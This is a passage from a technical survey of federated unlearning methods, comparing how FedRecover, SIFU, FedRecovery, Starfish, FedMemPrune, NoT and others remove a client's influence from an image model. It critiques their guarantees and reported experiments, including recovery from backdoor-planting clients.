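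Most of that saving comes from the schedule. Out of 2,000 rounds, warm-up takes 20, periodic correction 197 and final tuning 5, a total of 222 rounds, or 11%. Abnormality fixing added only about one percentage point. With more strongly non-IID data, the estimates crossed the threshold more often and the saving shrank.

The estimates were also necessary in these experiments. When Cao and colleagues kept the scheduled exact rounds but skipped the estimated ones, test error on MNIST rose from 5–10% to 52–68%.

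They measured forgetting only by test error and backdoor success. These are sensible measures of recovery from an attack, but don't show how much of an ordinary client's data the model still reveals.

### What the guarantee covers

Cao and colleagues also prove a bound on the distance between the recovered model ŵₜ and the retrained model wₜ after t rounds:

‖ŵₜ − wₜ‖ ≤ qᵗ ‖ŵ₀ − w₀‖ + ηM (1 − qᵗ) / (1 − q), where q = √(1 − ημ)

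Here η is the step size and M is the largest error in any estimated gradient. The proof requires each client's loss to be strongly convex, meaning it curves upwards at a rate of at least μ in every direction, and smooth, meaning its gradient changes at a rate of at most L. It also requires a step size no larger than 1/μ or 1/L, plain averaging, no abnormality fixing and correct identification of all malicious clients.

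The first term accounts for the difference in starting points and shrinks as q is raised to higher powers. The second term accounts for estimation error and levels off at ηM/(1 − q). In the running example, μ is 1 and η is 0.5, so an error of up to M in every estimate could move the result by at most about 1.7M.

Strong convexity implies a single minimum, as in the running example. Cao and colleagues acknowledge that the assumptions may fail for neural networks. The bound also depends on M but doesn't limit how large M can be. Cao and colleagues show that accuracy improves exponentially as the clients do more work, but only for M = 0, when the estimates are already perfect.

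Wei and colleagues' earlier finding that original and retrained networks lie in separate basins is a reason to expect sizeable errors. The line from w̄ to ŵ would then cross a ridge, and two pairs of differences would describe its curvature poorly.

### An independent retest

Khan, Shejwalkar and colleagues (2025) retested FedRecover in *Decoding FL Defenses* and found that it worked well on easy data. On MNIST, it raised accuracy from 80% after an attack to 91%, close to the original 92%. It fell 19 percentage points short on CIFAR-10 and 11 points short on FEMNIST, a set of handwritten characters divided by writer. Recovery on these two datasets was incomplete even without an attack. Results also worsened as client data became more non-IID. Khan and colleagues attribute this to local models drifting further from the global model, which makes the estimates less accurate.

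Their most damaging comparison gave plain retraining the same number of exact updates as FedRecover. With exact updates in 20% of rounds, FedRecover reached about 76% accuracy, while 40 rounds of retraining from scratch reached about 80%, so adding the estimated rounds made the model less accurate.

This seems to contradict the original experiments, in which the exact rounds alone left an error of over 50%. The difference is probably due to the training procedure. Clients in the original study processed one small batch of data per round with a small step size, so 222 rounds amounted to very little training. Khan and colleagues tuned FedAvg with several local passes per round, and it reached 98% accuracy on MNIST in 50 rounds. When retraining takes so few rounds, estimating updates saves little computation.

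Cao and colleagues had already found that when clients processed 50 batches per round, retraining needed 35% less communication than FedRecover but over 30 times as much client computing. FedRecover therefore makes most sense when local computing is the main constraint and the model is easy to estimate. If clients can do more local work per round, plain retraining is the better first option.

Khan and colleagues also consider FedRecover unsuitable for federations of phones, because each phone takes part in only a few rounds and leaves little history. FedRecover is better suited to hospitals or banks that take part in every round.

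### Later changes to storage and estimation

Saving everything takes a lot of storage. Both FedRecover studies needed around 200 GB for small models. Later methods save less. Jiang, Shen and colleagues (2024) proposed Crab in *Towards Efficient and Certified Recovery from Poisoning Attacks in Federated Learning*. Crab saves the rounds that changed the model most. It divides training into windows, each ending when the loss has fallen by a fixed percentage since the window began. If training cuts the loss by 90% and each window covers a 20% fall, there are ten windows.

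Within each window, Crab's server uses the Kullback–Leibler divergence to measure how far the model's output distribution moved between consecutive rounds. It saves only the rounds with the largest movements and keeps only the updates from the clients that contributed most to them. This selection is designed to avoid missing rounds of rapid change, which FedEraser's fixed interval can miss. Crab also restarts from a later saved model instead of the initial one. Jiang and colleagues report faster recovery and lower memory use than earlier methods, with a marginal loss of performance.

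Lang and colleagues took a different approach in 2025 and compressed the saved updates. Their method, MEDU, has three steps:

1. In each round, the server saves the updates of a random subset of clients.
2. For each of those clients, it saves only the blocks of weights whose update differs noticeably from the last saved one.
3. It rounds the saved values to a coarse grid after adding random noise, and subtracts the same noise when it reads them back. This keeps the rounding errors from all leaning the same way, so they tend to cancel when the server adds up many updates.

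MEDU cut storage by a factor of 32 with little further loss of accuracy, and on CIFAR-10 the compressed version sometimes did better than the uncompressed one. But MEDU compresses the input to plain replay, so replay's error remains.

The remaining clients can repair much of that damage. After MEDU removed a client from a CIFAR-10 model using 4.9% of the usual storage, five clients continued training. Accuracy was 49.1% after one round, 62.5% after five and 67.0% after ten, compared with 69.5% for full retraining. The result is promising for a server that can reach only a few clients, although a fair test would also have those five clients train a fresh model for ten rounds.

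UnlearnGuard, from *Poisoning Attacks and Defenses to Federated Unlearning* (2025), estimates client updates with almost the same formula as FedRecover. It predicts each update from the client's saved gradient and an L-BFGS product, and uses exact updates when necessary. *FedUHB* (2024) instead uses momentum, a standard way to speed up training by adding part of the previous step to each new one. In its tests, FedEraser took 0.7 seconds longer per round than FedUHB, and FedRecover took more than twice as long. Given the retest of FedRecover, making ordinary training faster looks like a serious alternative to estimating updates.

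Chen and colleagues kept FedEraser's rule in 2026 but changed how clients compute their updates, both in the original training and in calibration. Before training locally, the clients send in their gradients and receive the average, which each client uses to correct its local problem. In the running example, if the clients solved that corrected problem exactly, every update would shrink to zero as the original model converged. Client one would no longer leave a long update that only reflected its disagreement with client three, so the saved lengths would make more sense to reuse.

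The method needs an extra exchange of messages in each round, which is a drawback on the wireless networks it is meant for. Chen and colleagues therefore choose bandwidth, transmission power and processor speed together to minimise the total delay. Their formula for the number of calibration rounds again assumes a strongly convex loss and requires the ratio between old and new update lengths to stay within fixed limits.

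Stored history also creates a privacy risk. Cao and colleagues point out that an attacker who breaks into the server after training would find every client's updates, which the server could otherwise have discarded. An operator that saves this history to honour deletion requests therefore has to protect it and delete the departing client's updates from it.

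## Subtracting stored contributions, rolling back and adding noise

FedEraser and FedRecover rebuild the model round by round, which requires work from the remaining clients. A server can also use its records with less work, by subtracting the target client's total contribution from the final model or by returning to a model saved before that client had much influence. Neither approach gives exactly the model that retraining without the client would produce, so some methods also add random noise to hide the remaining difference.

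### Subtracting a client's total contribution

The final model is the initial model plus the average update from every round. Wu, Zhu and Mitra (2022), in *Federated Unlearning with Knowledge Distillation*, therefore subtract the target client's share of those averages:

w′ = w − (1/N) Σₜ Δₜ

Here w is the final model, N is the number of clients and Δₜ is the target client's update in round t. In the running example, client three's four updates add up to 15.75, and a third of that is 5.25. Subtracting 5.25 takes the model from 3.75 to −1.5, far below the retrained model's value of 0.9375.

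Like plain replay, it overshoots because it removes client three's updates but keeps the other clients' reactions to them. The updates of clients one and two add up to −4.5, a third of which is −1.5. Once the original model had settled near 4, each further round of training would lower the result by about 1.

Wu and colleagues also considered dividing the remaining updates by N − 1, as if the target client had never joined. That is plain replay, which ends at −2.25. They divide by N instead because the larger factor magnifies the error.

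The main advantage is low storage. Wu, Zhu and colleagues point out in *Unlearning Backdoor Attacks in Federated Learning*, a later version of the work, that the server needs to store only a running total of each client's updates. For ten clients, this takes the space of ten models, however long training lasts.

### Repairing the damage by distillation

Subtraction leaves a badly damaged model, which Wu and colleagues repair by distillation. The original global model acts as the teacher and the subtracted model as the student. The server runs both on unlabelled data and trains the student to match the teacher's probabilities. These contain more information than a label. For a picture of a 7, for example, the teacher may give some probability to 1 and 9 but very little to 3 and 8. To make such differences easier to learn, the server divides the model's raw scores zᵢ by a "temperature" T before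 converting them to probabilities:

qᵢ = exp(zᵢ/T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ/T)

A higher temperature spreads the probability more evenly across the classes. No client has to take part.

The 2022 experiments used ten clients for MNIST and CIFAR-10, and five for GTSRB, a dataset of German traffic signs. One client planted a backdoor. For distillation, the server had as many unlabelled images as a single client held. Each cell in the table gives the test accuracy, then the backdoor's success rate, both in per cent.

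| Model | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | GTSRB |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 98.0 / 99.7 | 80.8 / 99.4 | 93.0 / 100 |
| After subtraction | 52.2 / 0 | 10.0 / 0 | 3.9 / 0 |
| After distillation | 97.7 / 0 | 78.8 / 6.4 | 92.1 / 0 |
| Retrained | 98.2 / 0 | 79.5 / 7.0 | 92.7 / 0 |

An accuracy of 10% on CIFAR-10 is no better than guessing among ten classes, so the backdoor's zero success rate at that stage means little. The results after distillation are much more impressive, because accuracy came within one percentage point of retraining and the backdoor did not return. The 6–7% backdoor success rate on CIFAR-10 reflects ordinary mistakes, since the retrained model makes them too.

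The later version tested eight combinations of dataset and network, and its comparisons help show what subtraction contributes. Distilling into a randomly initialised model worked as well as distilling into the subtracted model on MNIST, but gave accuracy 6 to 11 points lower on CIFAR-10. The subtracted model had therefore kept something useful, even though it classified badly. When the remaining clients continued training without subtraction, the backdoor still worked 76–100% of the time. Subtraction followed by the same kind of training removed the backdoor about as well as distillation did.

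However, backdoors are an easy test for distillation because clean images don't contain the trigger, so the student model never learns how the teacher responds to it. In one MNIST experiment, Wu and colleagues had four attackers plant different backdoors and then subtracted only one attacker's updates. The other three backdoors kept working after the subtraction, until distillation suppressed them as well.

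Unlike a backdoor, ordinary private data could still influence the student through the teacher. If the target client was the only one with pictures of some class, the student could relearn that class from the teacher's outputs on similar pictures in the server's dataset. The running example is an extreme case. The model's only output is w, so a student that matched the teacher would return to 3.75. Wu and colleagues conclude that the target's private information does not pass to the student as long as the server doesn't use the target's data, but their experiments only support this for backdoors.

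The server also needs suitable data of its own. *FedQUIT* (2024) needs neither server data nor stored updates. It builds a modified teacher from the current model, and the target client distils from that teacher using the client's own records, so the method can't be used once the client has left.

### Going back to an earlier model

The server can instead return to a model saved before the target client had much influence and continue training without that client. *SIFU* (Fraboni, Van Waerebeke and colleagues, 2022) gives a way to choose the saved model.

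Ideally, the server would measure a client's influence as the distance between the current model and the model that the others would have trained without it. This distance is called the model's sensitivity to the client, but computing it requires retraining. SIFU uses an upper bound instead. In each round s, the server calculates dₛ, the distance between the average update of all clients and the average without the client in question. It then combines these distances:

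Ψ(n) = Σₛ B^(K(n−s)) dₛ, for rounds s = 1 to n

K is the number of local steps per round. B measures how later training changes an earlier difference. It is below 1 if the losses are strongly convex, 1 if they are merely convex, and above 1 otherwise. Fraboni and colleagues prove that, if the losses are smooth, Ψ is never smaller than the true sensitivity.

In the running example, d is 1.5 in every round. In round three, the average update is +0.5 with client three and −1 without it. The formula for strongly convex losses gives B = 0.75 here.

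| Round | True sensitivity | Ψ with B = 0.75 | Ψ with B = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| 2 | 2.25 | 2.63 | 3 |
| 3 | 2.63 | 3.47 | 4.5 |
| 4 | 2.81 | 4.10 | 6 |

The method then works as follows:

1. During training, the server tracks Ψ for every client and keeps the last model for which that client's Ψ was at or below a threshold Ψ*. It needs to save only one model per client.
2. When a client asks to leave, the server loads the model saved for that client and adds Gaussian (bell-curve) noise with standard deviation σ to every weight.
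3. The remaining clients train from there.

SIFU also handles a series of unlearning requests. A later request may roll the server back to a model from before an earlier request, and the guarantee still covers every client that has left.

The noise is necessary because the saved model still contains some of the client's influence, and further training may not remove it. Fraboni and colleagues show this for linear regression with more weights than records. Gradient descent on the other clients' records never changes the weights in some directions, so whatever a deleted record contributed in those directions remains, however long training continues.

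### What the guarantee promises

The amount of noise determines how strong a guarantee the server can give. SIFU and several related methods use a definition borrowed from differential privacy, a mathematical standard for limiting what an output reveals about any one person's data. For every set S of possible models, it requires

P(unlearned model in S) ≤ e^ε · P(retrained model in S) + δ

and the same inequality with the two models swapped. Both models receive the same kind of noise, since otherwise an observer could easily tell them apart. In plain words, no outcome may be much more likely for one model than for the other. The factor e^ε limits the ratio between the probabilities, and δ is a small allowance for exceptions. With ε = 0.1, the ratio is at most about 1.1, apart from that allowance.

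To meet this standard, SIFU sets the threshold at

Ψ* = εσ / √(2 ln(1.25/δ))

A stronger guarantee (smaller ε) therefore requires either more noise or an earlier model. Fraboni and colleagues used ε = 10 and δ = 0.01 in their experiments. Since e¹⁰ is about 22,000, an outcome can be about 22,000 times as likely under one model as under the other, which is a very weak guarantee. The formula comes from a theorem that holds only for ε below 1. At ε = 10, the noise it prescribes gives a δ of about 0.04 rather than 0.01.

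The theory has a further gap for neural networks, for which it requires B above 1. With B = 1.01 and five local steps per round, a difference from 100 rounds earlier would be multiplied by about 145, and the server would almost always have to restart training from the beginning. Fraboni and colleagues set B = 1 instead. They compared Ψ with the true sensitivity across many training settings, and Ψ was large enough every time. These results support their choice, but the guarantee for neural networks is then empirical.

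### When rolling back saves work

In the running example, with the same ε and δ and with σ = 1, the threshold is about 3.2. If B = 1, the server can return to the model after round two, which is 3. With σ = 0.1, the threshold is only 0.32, which is below client three's sensitivity after a single round, so the server has to return to w = 0 and retrain completely. For a stronger privacy guarantee, with ε = 0.5, keeping even the round-one model would require noise with a standard deviation of 9.3, although the model should end up at 0.9375.

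Rollback tends to save little when the target client took part from the first round, because that client's Ψ starts growing immediately and early updates are often the largest. The server then has to discard every model after the threshold, along with the other clients' contributions to them. If the target client joined in round 50, its Ψ is zero until then, so the server can return to the round-49 model without adding noise.

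In its experiments, SIFU was still 52% faster than retraining on average, counted in rounds, even though every client was available from the start. FedEraser needed 12% more rounds than retraining. The experiments used 100 clients with 100 records each and five image datasets: MNIST, Fashion-MNIST (clothing), CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and CelebA (celebrities). The server removed ten clients at a time in three successive requests, and after each one the remaining clients trained until the model reached a fixed accuracy.

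The lenient ε probably explains part of the saving. Another likely reason is that the server drew only 5 to 20 of the 100 clients in each round, so any one client's influence built up slowly. The proof, however, assumes that every client takes part in every round. SIFU's model was also slightly more accurate on the removed clients' data than the retrained model, which is consistent with some influence remaining.

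The guarantee also covers each departing client separately. When several leave at once, SIFU applies the threshold to the largest individual Ψ, not to their combined influence. In the MNIST experiments, each group of ten clients held pictures of the same digit, so a group's combined influence was probably much larger than any one client's.

Fraboni and colleagues also tried adding noise to the final model without rolling back. This worked fairly well on MNIST and CelebA, but CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 required so much noise that the model could not recover. Noise can hide a small difference from the retrained model, but another step, such as rolling back, has to make the difference small first.

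### FedRecovery: subtraction with noise

*FedRecovery* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2023) reduces the difference through more careful subtraction. It removes a weighted sum of "gradient residuals" from the final model, then adds Gaussian noise. A gradient residual is the change that the target client's gradient makes to a round's average.

The running example shows why the weights matter. Client three's residual, expressed as a change in w, is +1.5 in every round. Subtracting all four residuals in full would take w from 3.75 to −2.25, the same result as plain replay. But each round of training halves any earlier difference, so by the end only 1/8 of the first residual's effect remains, along with 1/4 of the second's, 1/2 of the third's and all of the fourth's. Using these fractions as weights makes the total to subtract 2.8125, which gives exactly 0.9375.

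In a neural network, later training can shrink, enlarge or redirect an earlier change, so no simple set of weights is exactly right. The noise has to cover the remaining error. FedRecovery's guarantee has the same (ε, δ) form as SIFU's, although *Differential privacy and game theory in cybersecurity* (Zhang, 2024) uses β instead of δ. FedRecovery does not assume that the loss is convex or require clients to do recovery training, but the server needs their past submissions and has to know which came from the target client.

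The price is accuracy. If the unlearned and retrained models are at most a distance D apart before the noise, the standard formula sets its standard deviation at

σ = D √(2 ln(1.25/δ)) / ε

For ε = 0.5 and δ = 0.01, this is about 6.2D for every weight. In a model with a million weights, the combined noise would move the model about 6,200 times as far as the error it is meant to hide. Halving ε doubles the noise. A useful guarantee for a large network therefore requires an extremely small D and a proof that D is that small.

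Zhang, Zhu and colleagues report that FedRecovery produces a model that performs similarly to the retrained one on real datasets. However, the definition adds noise to both models, so they could perform similarly because both had lost accuracy. A fair test of how much accuracy the noise removes would compare FedRecovery's model with a retrained model without noise.

Some federations add noise during training to protect their clients' privacy. *Upcycling Noise for Federated Unlearning* (2024) counts that noise towards the unlearning guarantee. Its method first retracts the target client's local model, then adds more noise to strengthen the guarantee. Reusing the training noise should lose less accuracy, but only in a federation that has already accepted the loss from private training.

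### Starfish: using history that no single server can read

Most of these methods let the server see, or at least store, each client's updates. SIFU can avoid this, because each client can compute its own d from its local model and the new global model. Methods that estimate updates, such as FedRecover, need the full history, which creates a privacy risk.

*Privacy-Preserving Federated Unlearning with Certified Client Removal* (Liu, Ye and colleagues, 2024) proposes Starfish, which divides the history between two servers that must not share what they hold. Each client splits every number in its update into two random-looking parts. Suppose the servers work modulo 101, keeping only the remainder after dividing by 101. To send 5, client three could give 37 to one server and 69 to the other. The parts add up to 106, which leaves a remainder of 5, but neither part reveals anything on its own.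 Real systems do the same with a much larger prime number.

Each server can add its parts without help. To multiply or compare numbers, the two have to exchange messages, and division and square roots cost more still. Starfish therefore adapts FedRecover to reduce these operations:

1. During training, each client sends the servers its gradient, the gradient's length and an error threshold, all in split form. The global models remain public.
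2. When a client leaves, the servers compare the direction of its update in each round with the direction in which the global model moved. They keep a fixed fraction of rounds, those with the closest match.
3. For the selected rounds, they estimate the remaining clients' updates with L-BFGS, as FedRecover does.
4. At regular intervals, they check the estimates. If any entry for a client exceeds that client's threshold, the client computes an exact update.

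The client sends the length, so the servers don't have to compute a square root. They can also rank two fractions u₁/v₁ and u₂/v₂ without dividing, by comparing u₁v₂ with u₂v₁. Because each client has its own threshold, the servers don't have to sort all the clients' gradients together.

Liu, Ye and colleagues do not let the target client calculate the match, because a malicious client could falsify it to protect a backdoor. But the client still reports the length of its gradient, which is used in the same calculation. A client that overstated this length would make the match look weaker, and the servers might then pass over the rounds in which it did the most damage. Liu, Ye and colleagues exclude this possibility in their security model by assuming that everyone follows the protocol. Starfish is therefore better suited to honest clients that want to leave than to attackers.

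"Certified" also has a different meaning here. Liu, Ye and colleagues bound the distance between the Starfish model and the retrained model under certain assumptions, whereas FedRecovery guarantees that its unlearned model is statistically hard to tell apart from the retrained one. To provide FedRecovery's kind of guarantee, the Starfish servers would have to add noise in proportion to the bound.

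Crab reduces storage by keeping only the rounds and clients that changed the model most, but it has to select them during training, before anyone knows which clients will leave. Starfish selects rounds after a client asks to be removed, so it can pick the ones that mattered most for that client. Its servers have to keep every client's update from every round until the request, so the selection reduces computation and messages but not storage.

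## Changing the model's weights directly

A server that kept no record of training can still change the current model's weights by a rule. Methods in this family usually work in two steps. First, the server deletes, resets, negates or rescales some of the weights, which should remove what the model learned only from the target client. Then the remaining clients fine-tune the model, a step also called recovery training, which should restore whatever their data supports.

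Damaging the model first has no obvious benefit, and it doesn't help in the running example. When only clients one and two train, each round halves the model's distance from their best value, 1.

| Starting point | Model | Distance from 1 | Rounds to come within 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight deleted or reset (training from scratch) | 0 | 1 | 4 |
| Old model, undamaged | 3.75 | 2.75 | 5 |
| Weight negated | −3.75 | 4.75 | 6 |

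In the one-weight example, deleting or resetting the weight restarts training, and negating it is worse than leaving it alone. Any gain from damaging the weights must therefore come from properties of real networks that the example lacks. A real network's loss has many minima, so an undamaged model can settle near its old weights during fine-tuning without forgetting. A real network also has many layers, so the server can damage one part and keep useful features in another.

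### Pruning the channels of one class

Each layer of a convolutional image network contains channels, which are filters that respond to particular visual patterns. In *Federated Unlearning via Class-Discriminative Pruning*, Wang, Guo and colleagues (2021) found one channel in a standard network that always responded to heads and another that responded to text. The text channel helps the network recognise airliners and digital watches, but is mostly inactive for cats and dogs. If recognising a class depends on channels that other classes hardly use, deleting those channels should remove the network's ability to recognise that class.

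To find them, Wang and colleagues borrowed TF-IDF, a formula from text search. It ranks a word highly for a document if the word is frequent there and rare in other documents. Here the channels take the place of words and the classes take the place of documents:

1. Each participating client runs its images through the model and records how strongly each channel responds, on average, to each class. It sends the server only these averages.
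2. The server averages the clients' figures and computes a score for each channel j and the target class u:

   score = (aᵤⱼ / Σᵢ aᵤᵢ) × log((1 + C) / (1 + Cⱼ))

Here aᵤⱼ is the channel's average response to the class, and C is the number of classes. Cⱼ is the number of classes to which channel j responds at least as strongly as the average channel does.
3. The server deletes the highest-scoring channels, between 5% and 15% depending on the network and dataset.
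4. The clients fine-tune the pruned model on data without the target class.

With ten classes, the logarithm is log(11/2), about 1.7, for a channel that responds strongly only to the target class. For a channel that responds strongly to all ten, it is log(11/11), or zero, so the server keeps that channel even if the target class relies on it heavily.

Wang and colleagues tested the method with 100 clients, 25 of them active in each round. The table gives accuracy in per cent for ResNet-20, a small residual network.

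| Model | CIFAR-10, target class | CIFAR-10, other classes | CIFAR-100, target class | CIFAR-100, other classes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 91.5 | 83.3 | 54.0 | 50.0 |
| After pruning | 0 | 20.8 | 0 | 5.4 |
| After fine-tuning | 0 | 86.4 | 0 | 57.2 |
| Retrained | 0 | 86.3 | 0 | 57.1 |

The method was about nine times as fast as retraining on CIFAR-10 and ten times as fast on CIFAR-100. The success rates of membership inference attacks on the unlearned and retrained CIFAR-10 models differed by at most 0.63 percentage points.

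The zero accuracy on the forgotten class straight after pruning is weak evidence of selective forgetting, because accuracy on the other nine CIFAR-10 classes fell to 20.8% at the same time. Random guessing among the nine would give 11%. In a deeper network, accuracy on those classes fell to 11.6%. The deleted channels evidently mattered to every class. Wang and colleagues argue that the fast recovery shows they cut the right channels, because those channels no longer interfere with fine-tuning. Deleting the same number of channels at random would have tested this, but they compared their method only with retraining and a method based on Fisher information.

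The approach works better for removing a class than for removing a client. Pictures of the same class share visual features whichever client holds them, so a few clients can estimate which channels the class uses. Clients usually hold overlapping classes, so a client rarely has channels of its own unless it is the only holder of some class. If the server scored channels by client, clients with similar pictures would get nearly the same scores, and the server would delete the same channels whichever of them was leaving. Removing a single record is harder still because the server cannot judge its contribution without seeing the data, so Wang and colleagues leave this to later work.

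Clients also need the target class's images to compute the scores, so they can't delete those images first. When the data was skewed so that each CIFAR-10 client held only one class, fine-tuning took 181 rounds instead of 113, and accuracy on the remaining classes was 66.9% instead of 80.1%. Skewed data makes any federated training harder, which probably explains part of the drop in accuracy.

### Resetting weights that the remaining clients barely use

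Wei and colleagues designed FedMemPrune to remove whole clients. Since retraining would relearn whatever the other clients' data also supports, only the rest, which they call memorised information, has to go. Their hypothesis is that this information is concentrated in weights that matter little to the remaining clients. The method follows from it:

1. The server sends the current model to the remaining clients. Each computes a gradient on its own data, and the server averages these gradients.
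2. The server selects the weights with the smallest average gradients, for example the lowest 40%.
3. It gives those weights new random values, using the same scheme as at the start of training.
4. The remaining clients fine-tune the model, for 20 to 40 rounds in the experiments.

The target client doesn't have to take part, and nobody needs its data.

Wei and colleagues measure forgetting by giving each of the target client's records a memorisation score. The score is high if the original model classifies the record correctly but models retrained without the client usually don't. The table shows how the reset share affected accuracy (in per cent) after one of ten clients left a CIFAR-10 federation with non-IID data.

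| Share of weights reset | Most memorised 5% of target data | All target data | Test data |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% (fine-tuning only) | 86.6 | 96.3 | 77.4 |
| 20% | 43.3 | 87.4 | 77.1 |
| 40% | 25.6 | 80.7 | 75.4 |
| 60% | 18.2 | 78.7 | 73.5 |
| 80% | 19.0 | 79.5 | 74.2 |
| Retrained | 15.9 | 80.4 | 74.9 |

Without a reset, the model fails to forget the target client's data and still recognises over five times as many of the most memorised records as the retrained model does. Its test accuracy is probably high because it still benefits from that data.

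Wei and colleagues prefer resetting 40% and describe higher shares as excessive forgetting. Their figures for the whole target dataset support this, but on the most memorised records, resetting 60% came closer to the retrained model. They also divide the target data into five groups by memorisation score. Averaged over these groups, the models with 40%, 60% and 80% reset were all about 3.5 percentage points from the retrained model, so the best argument for 40% is that it saves time.

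The right share also varies. Wei and colleagues used 30% or 40% for CIFAR-10 and for EMNIST, a set of handwritten characters, but 80% or 85% for CIFAR-100. They attribute the higher share to training on altered copies of the pictures, which they think packed the information into fewer weights. An operator can't tune the share against a retrained model, because having one would make unlearning unnecessary. Wei and colleagues suggest basing it on the proportion of weights that appear redundant.

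The reset matters most when clients hold similar data. In a test with nearly IID data, fine-tuning alone left accuracy on the target data at 99.6%, compared with 77.8% after retraining and 78.0% with FedMemPrune. FedMemPrune also worked when several clients left at once, but its speed advantage disappeared as the number of departing clients approached eight out of ten.

The evidence for the hypothesis about redundant weights is weaker than the evidence for resetting. Wei and colleagues also tried resetting the weights most important to the target data, which requires access to that data. Resetting those with the largest gradients made the model forget the most memorised records more thoroughly than FedMemPrune did, but cut test accuracy to 70.3%, compared with 73.7% for FedMemPrune. Selecting channels by the product of weight and gradient gave a test accuracy of 74.4%, and accuracy across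 the five groups was on average slightly closer to a retrained model's than FedMemPrune's was. Wei and colleagues acknowledge that the rules gave fairly similar results. Resetting many weights may matter more than which ones are reset. The comparison did not include a random selection, which would help to settle this. FedMemPrune's clearest advantage is that it works when the target data is no longer available.

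Averaging the gradients before ranking them can also make the server misjudge which weights matter. In the running example, if the model were at 1, clients one and two would send gradients of +1 and −1. These average to zero, so the server would treat the weight as redundant even though both clients' losses depend on it. Averaging squared gradients, as Fisher information does, would avoid this.

### Negating the first layer

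*NoT* (Khalil, Brunswic et al., 2025) uses a simpler operation. When a client asks to leave, the server multiplies the weights of one layer, usually the first, by −1, and the remaining clients fine-tune the resulting model. The server needs no history, no target data and no measurements to decide which weights to change. When only some records or a class must be deleted, the clients holding that data fine-tune on the rest of their data.

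Negation by itself removes no information, because anyone who obtained the model before fine-tuning could multiply the layer by −1 again and recover the original exactly. Pruning and resetting destroy some weights, whereas NoT depends entirely on fine-tuning to change the model permanently.

Khalil and colleagues argue that useful damage must push the model far from any good configuration (strength) but leave it in a state from which it can quickly become good again (resilience). Making all the weights random would satisfy only the strength requirement.

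#### Why the damage must be strong

For the first condition, they prove a lower limit on how long fine-tuning must run. Let δ be the difference between the loss on the target data and the loss on the remaining data. Then the training time t satisfies

t ≥ (change in δ)² / (L² × (fall in the remaining clients' loss + A))

L is the fastest rate at which δ can change with the weights, and A accounts for randomness in training. A fully trained model can reduce its loss very little further, so the limit is long. Damaging the model raises its loss and can shorten the limit.

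This gives negation no advantage in the running example, where δ = 49 − 9w and so L is 9. To get from 3.75 to 1, δ must change by 24.75 while the remaining clients' loss falls by 3.78, and the limit is 2 units of time, or four rounds at step size 0.5. From −3.75, δ must change by 42.75 while the loss falls by 11.28, and the limit is again 2. The loss falls further from the negated model, but δ also has to change more, and the two effects cancel when the loss is a simple quadratic.

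Khalil and colleagues estimated the limit for trained networks and described the predicted ratio of resource use between plain fine-tuning and NoT as close to the measured one, but their figures show a large gap. For a small CIFAR-10 network, the predicted ratio is about 65 and the measured ratio is 1.3. For the larger ResNet-18 on the same data, the ratios are about 2,900 and 1.1. The measurements also compare different degrees of unlearning, because plain fine-tuning stopped with more of the target data still recognisable. In any case, a lower limit on time cannot guarantee that unlearning will be fast.

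They also prove that, among changes that preserve the overall size of a layer's output, negation changes the output about as much as possible. This holds for ReLU, a common activation function that keeps positive signals and replaces negative ones with zero, when the positive and negative signals are about equally strong. Under similar assumptions, new random weights achieve about 68% of that maximum. A large change in a layer's output usually raises the loss, but not always.

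#### Why the model should recover quickly

The first of resilience's two parts concerns the gradients during fine-tuning. Khalil and colleagues prove that if the negated layer's signals are nearly symmetric around zero, the gradients in later layers have nearly the same distribution as before the negation. They expect this symmetry in very wide networks. In the negated layer and earlier layers, gradients won't explode but may vanish.

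Second, the negated layer should still be useful. They call a layer optimal if training can reach a good model with that layer frozen and all the others restarted from random weights. They prove that negation preserves this property for several types of activation function. With an odd function such as tanh, negating a layer only flips the sign of its output, so the next layer can compensate by flipping the sign of its own weights. With a sigmoid, which turns its input into a number between 0 and 1, the next layer also has to adjust a constant.

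ReLU doesn't allow this. If two inputs produce signals of 3 and 5, ReLU passes on both unchanged. After negation the signals are −3 and −5, and ReLU turns both into zero, so the next layer receives the same value for both inputs. Khalil and colleagues therefore only conjecture that the property holds approximately for ReLU. This gap is significant because ReLU networks such as ResNet-18 are common and were part of their own experiments.

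The proof has another limitation even where it applies. The good model it shows to exist is the original with signs flipped in two neighbouring layers, so it computes exactly the same outputs, including those for the target data. The theory therefore explains why a negated network can recover, but not why it should recover without the forgotten data. Evidence for that has to come from experiments.

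To test the second part of resilience, they froze the negated first layer, reinitialized all later layers and trained on the remaining data. On CIFAR-10, the small network matched full retraining at 82.3% test accuracy, and ResNet-18 reached 86.7%, compared with 87.7% for full retraining. These results support the conjecture, but a frozen random first layer would have been a useful control, because if it did equally well, we could conclude little about negation from this test.

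The frozen models also forgot better than NoT. Khalil and colleagues average the differences from retraining over four measures: accuracy on remaining, target and test data, and the success of membership inference. For ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, this average was 0.39 for the frozen version and 1.78 for NoT, and the frozen version needed only about 10% more communication. This fits Wei and colleagues' view that unlearning is close to partial retraining.

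#### What the experiments found

The table shows percentage accuracy on the target data after one of ten clients left a federation with IID data. Caltech-101 is a set of object photographs, and the vision transformer is a network that divides a picture into patches and relates them to each other.

| Dataset and network | Retrained | Fine-tuning only | NoT | NoT's communication, relative to retraining |
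|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, small network | 83.1 | 85.6 | 83.9 | 53% |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | 87.7 | 97.4 | 91.6 | 44% |
| CIFAR-100, ResNet-18 | 60.0 | 88.8 | 72.0 | 83% |
| Caltech-101, vision transformer | 48.3 | 94.2 | 50.8 | 46% |

NoT did best on the vision transformer, where fine-tuning alone caused almost no forgetting. Membership inference succeeded there 50.1% of the time after NoT, 49.7% after retraining and 73.8% after fine-tuning alone. On CIFAR-100, NoT left accuracy on the target data 12 points too high, and Wei and colleagues later found a similar shortfall on strongly memorised records. The small CIFAR-10 network is a weak test because fine-tuning alone came within 2.5 points of retraining.

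In a class-removal test with the vision transformer, fine-tuning alone left accuracy on the deleted class at 77.4%, while NoT reduced it to 0.7%. A model doesn't necessarily forget a class when fine-tuning leaves it out, so the pruning step in class-discriminative pruning may well be necessary.

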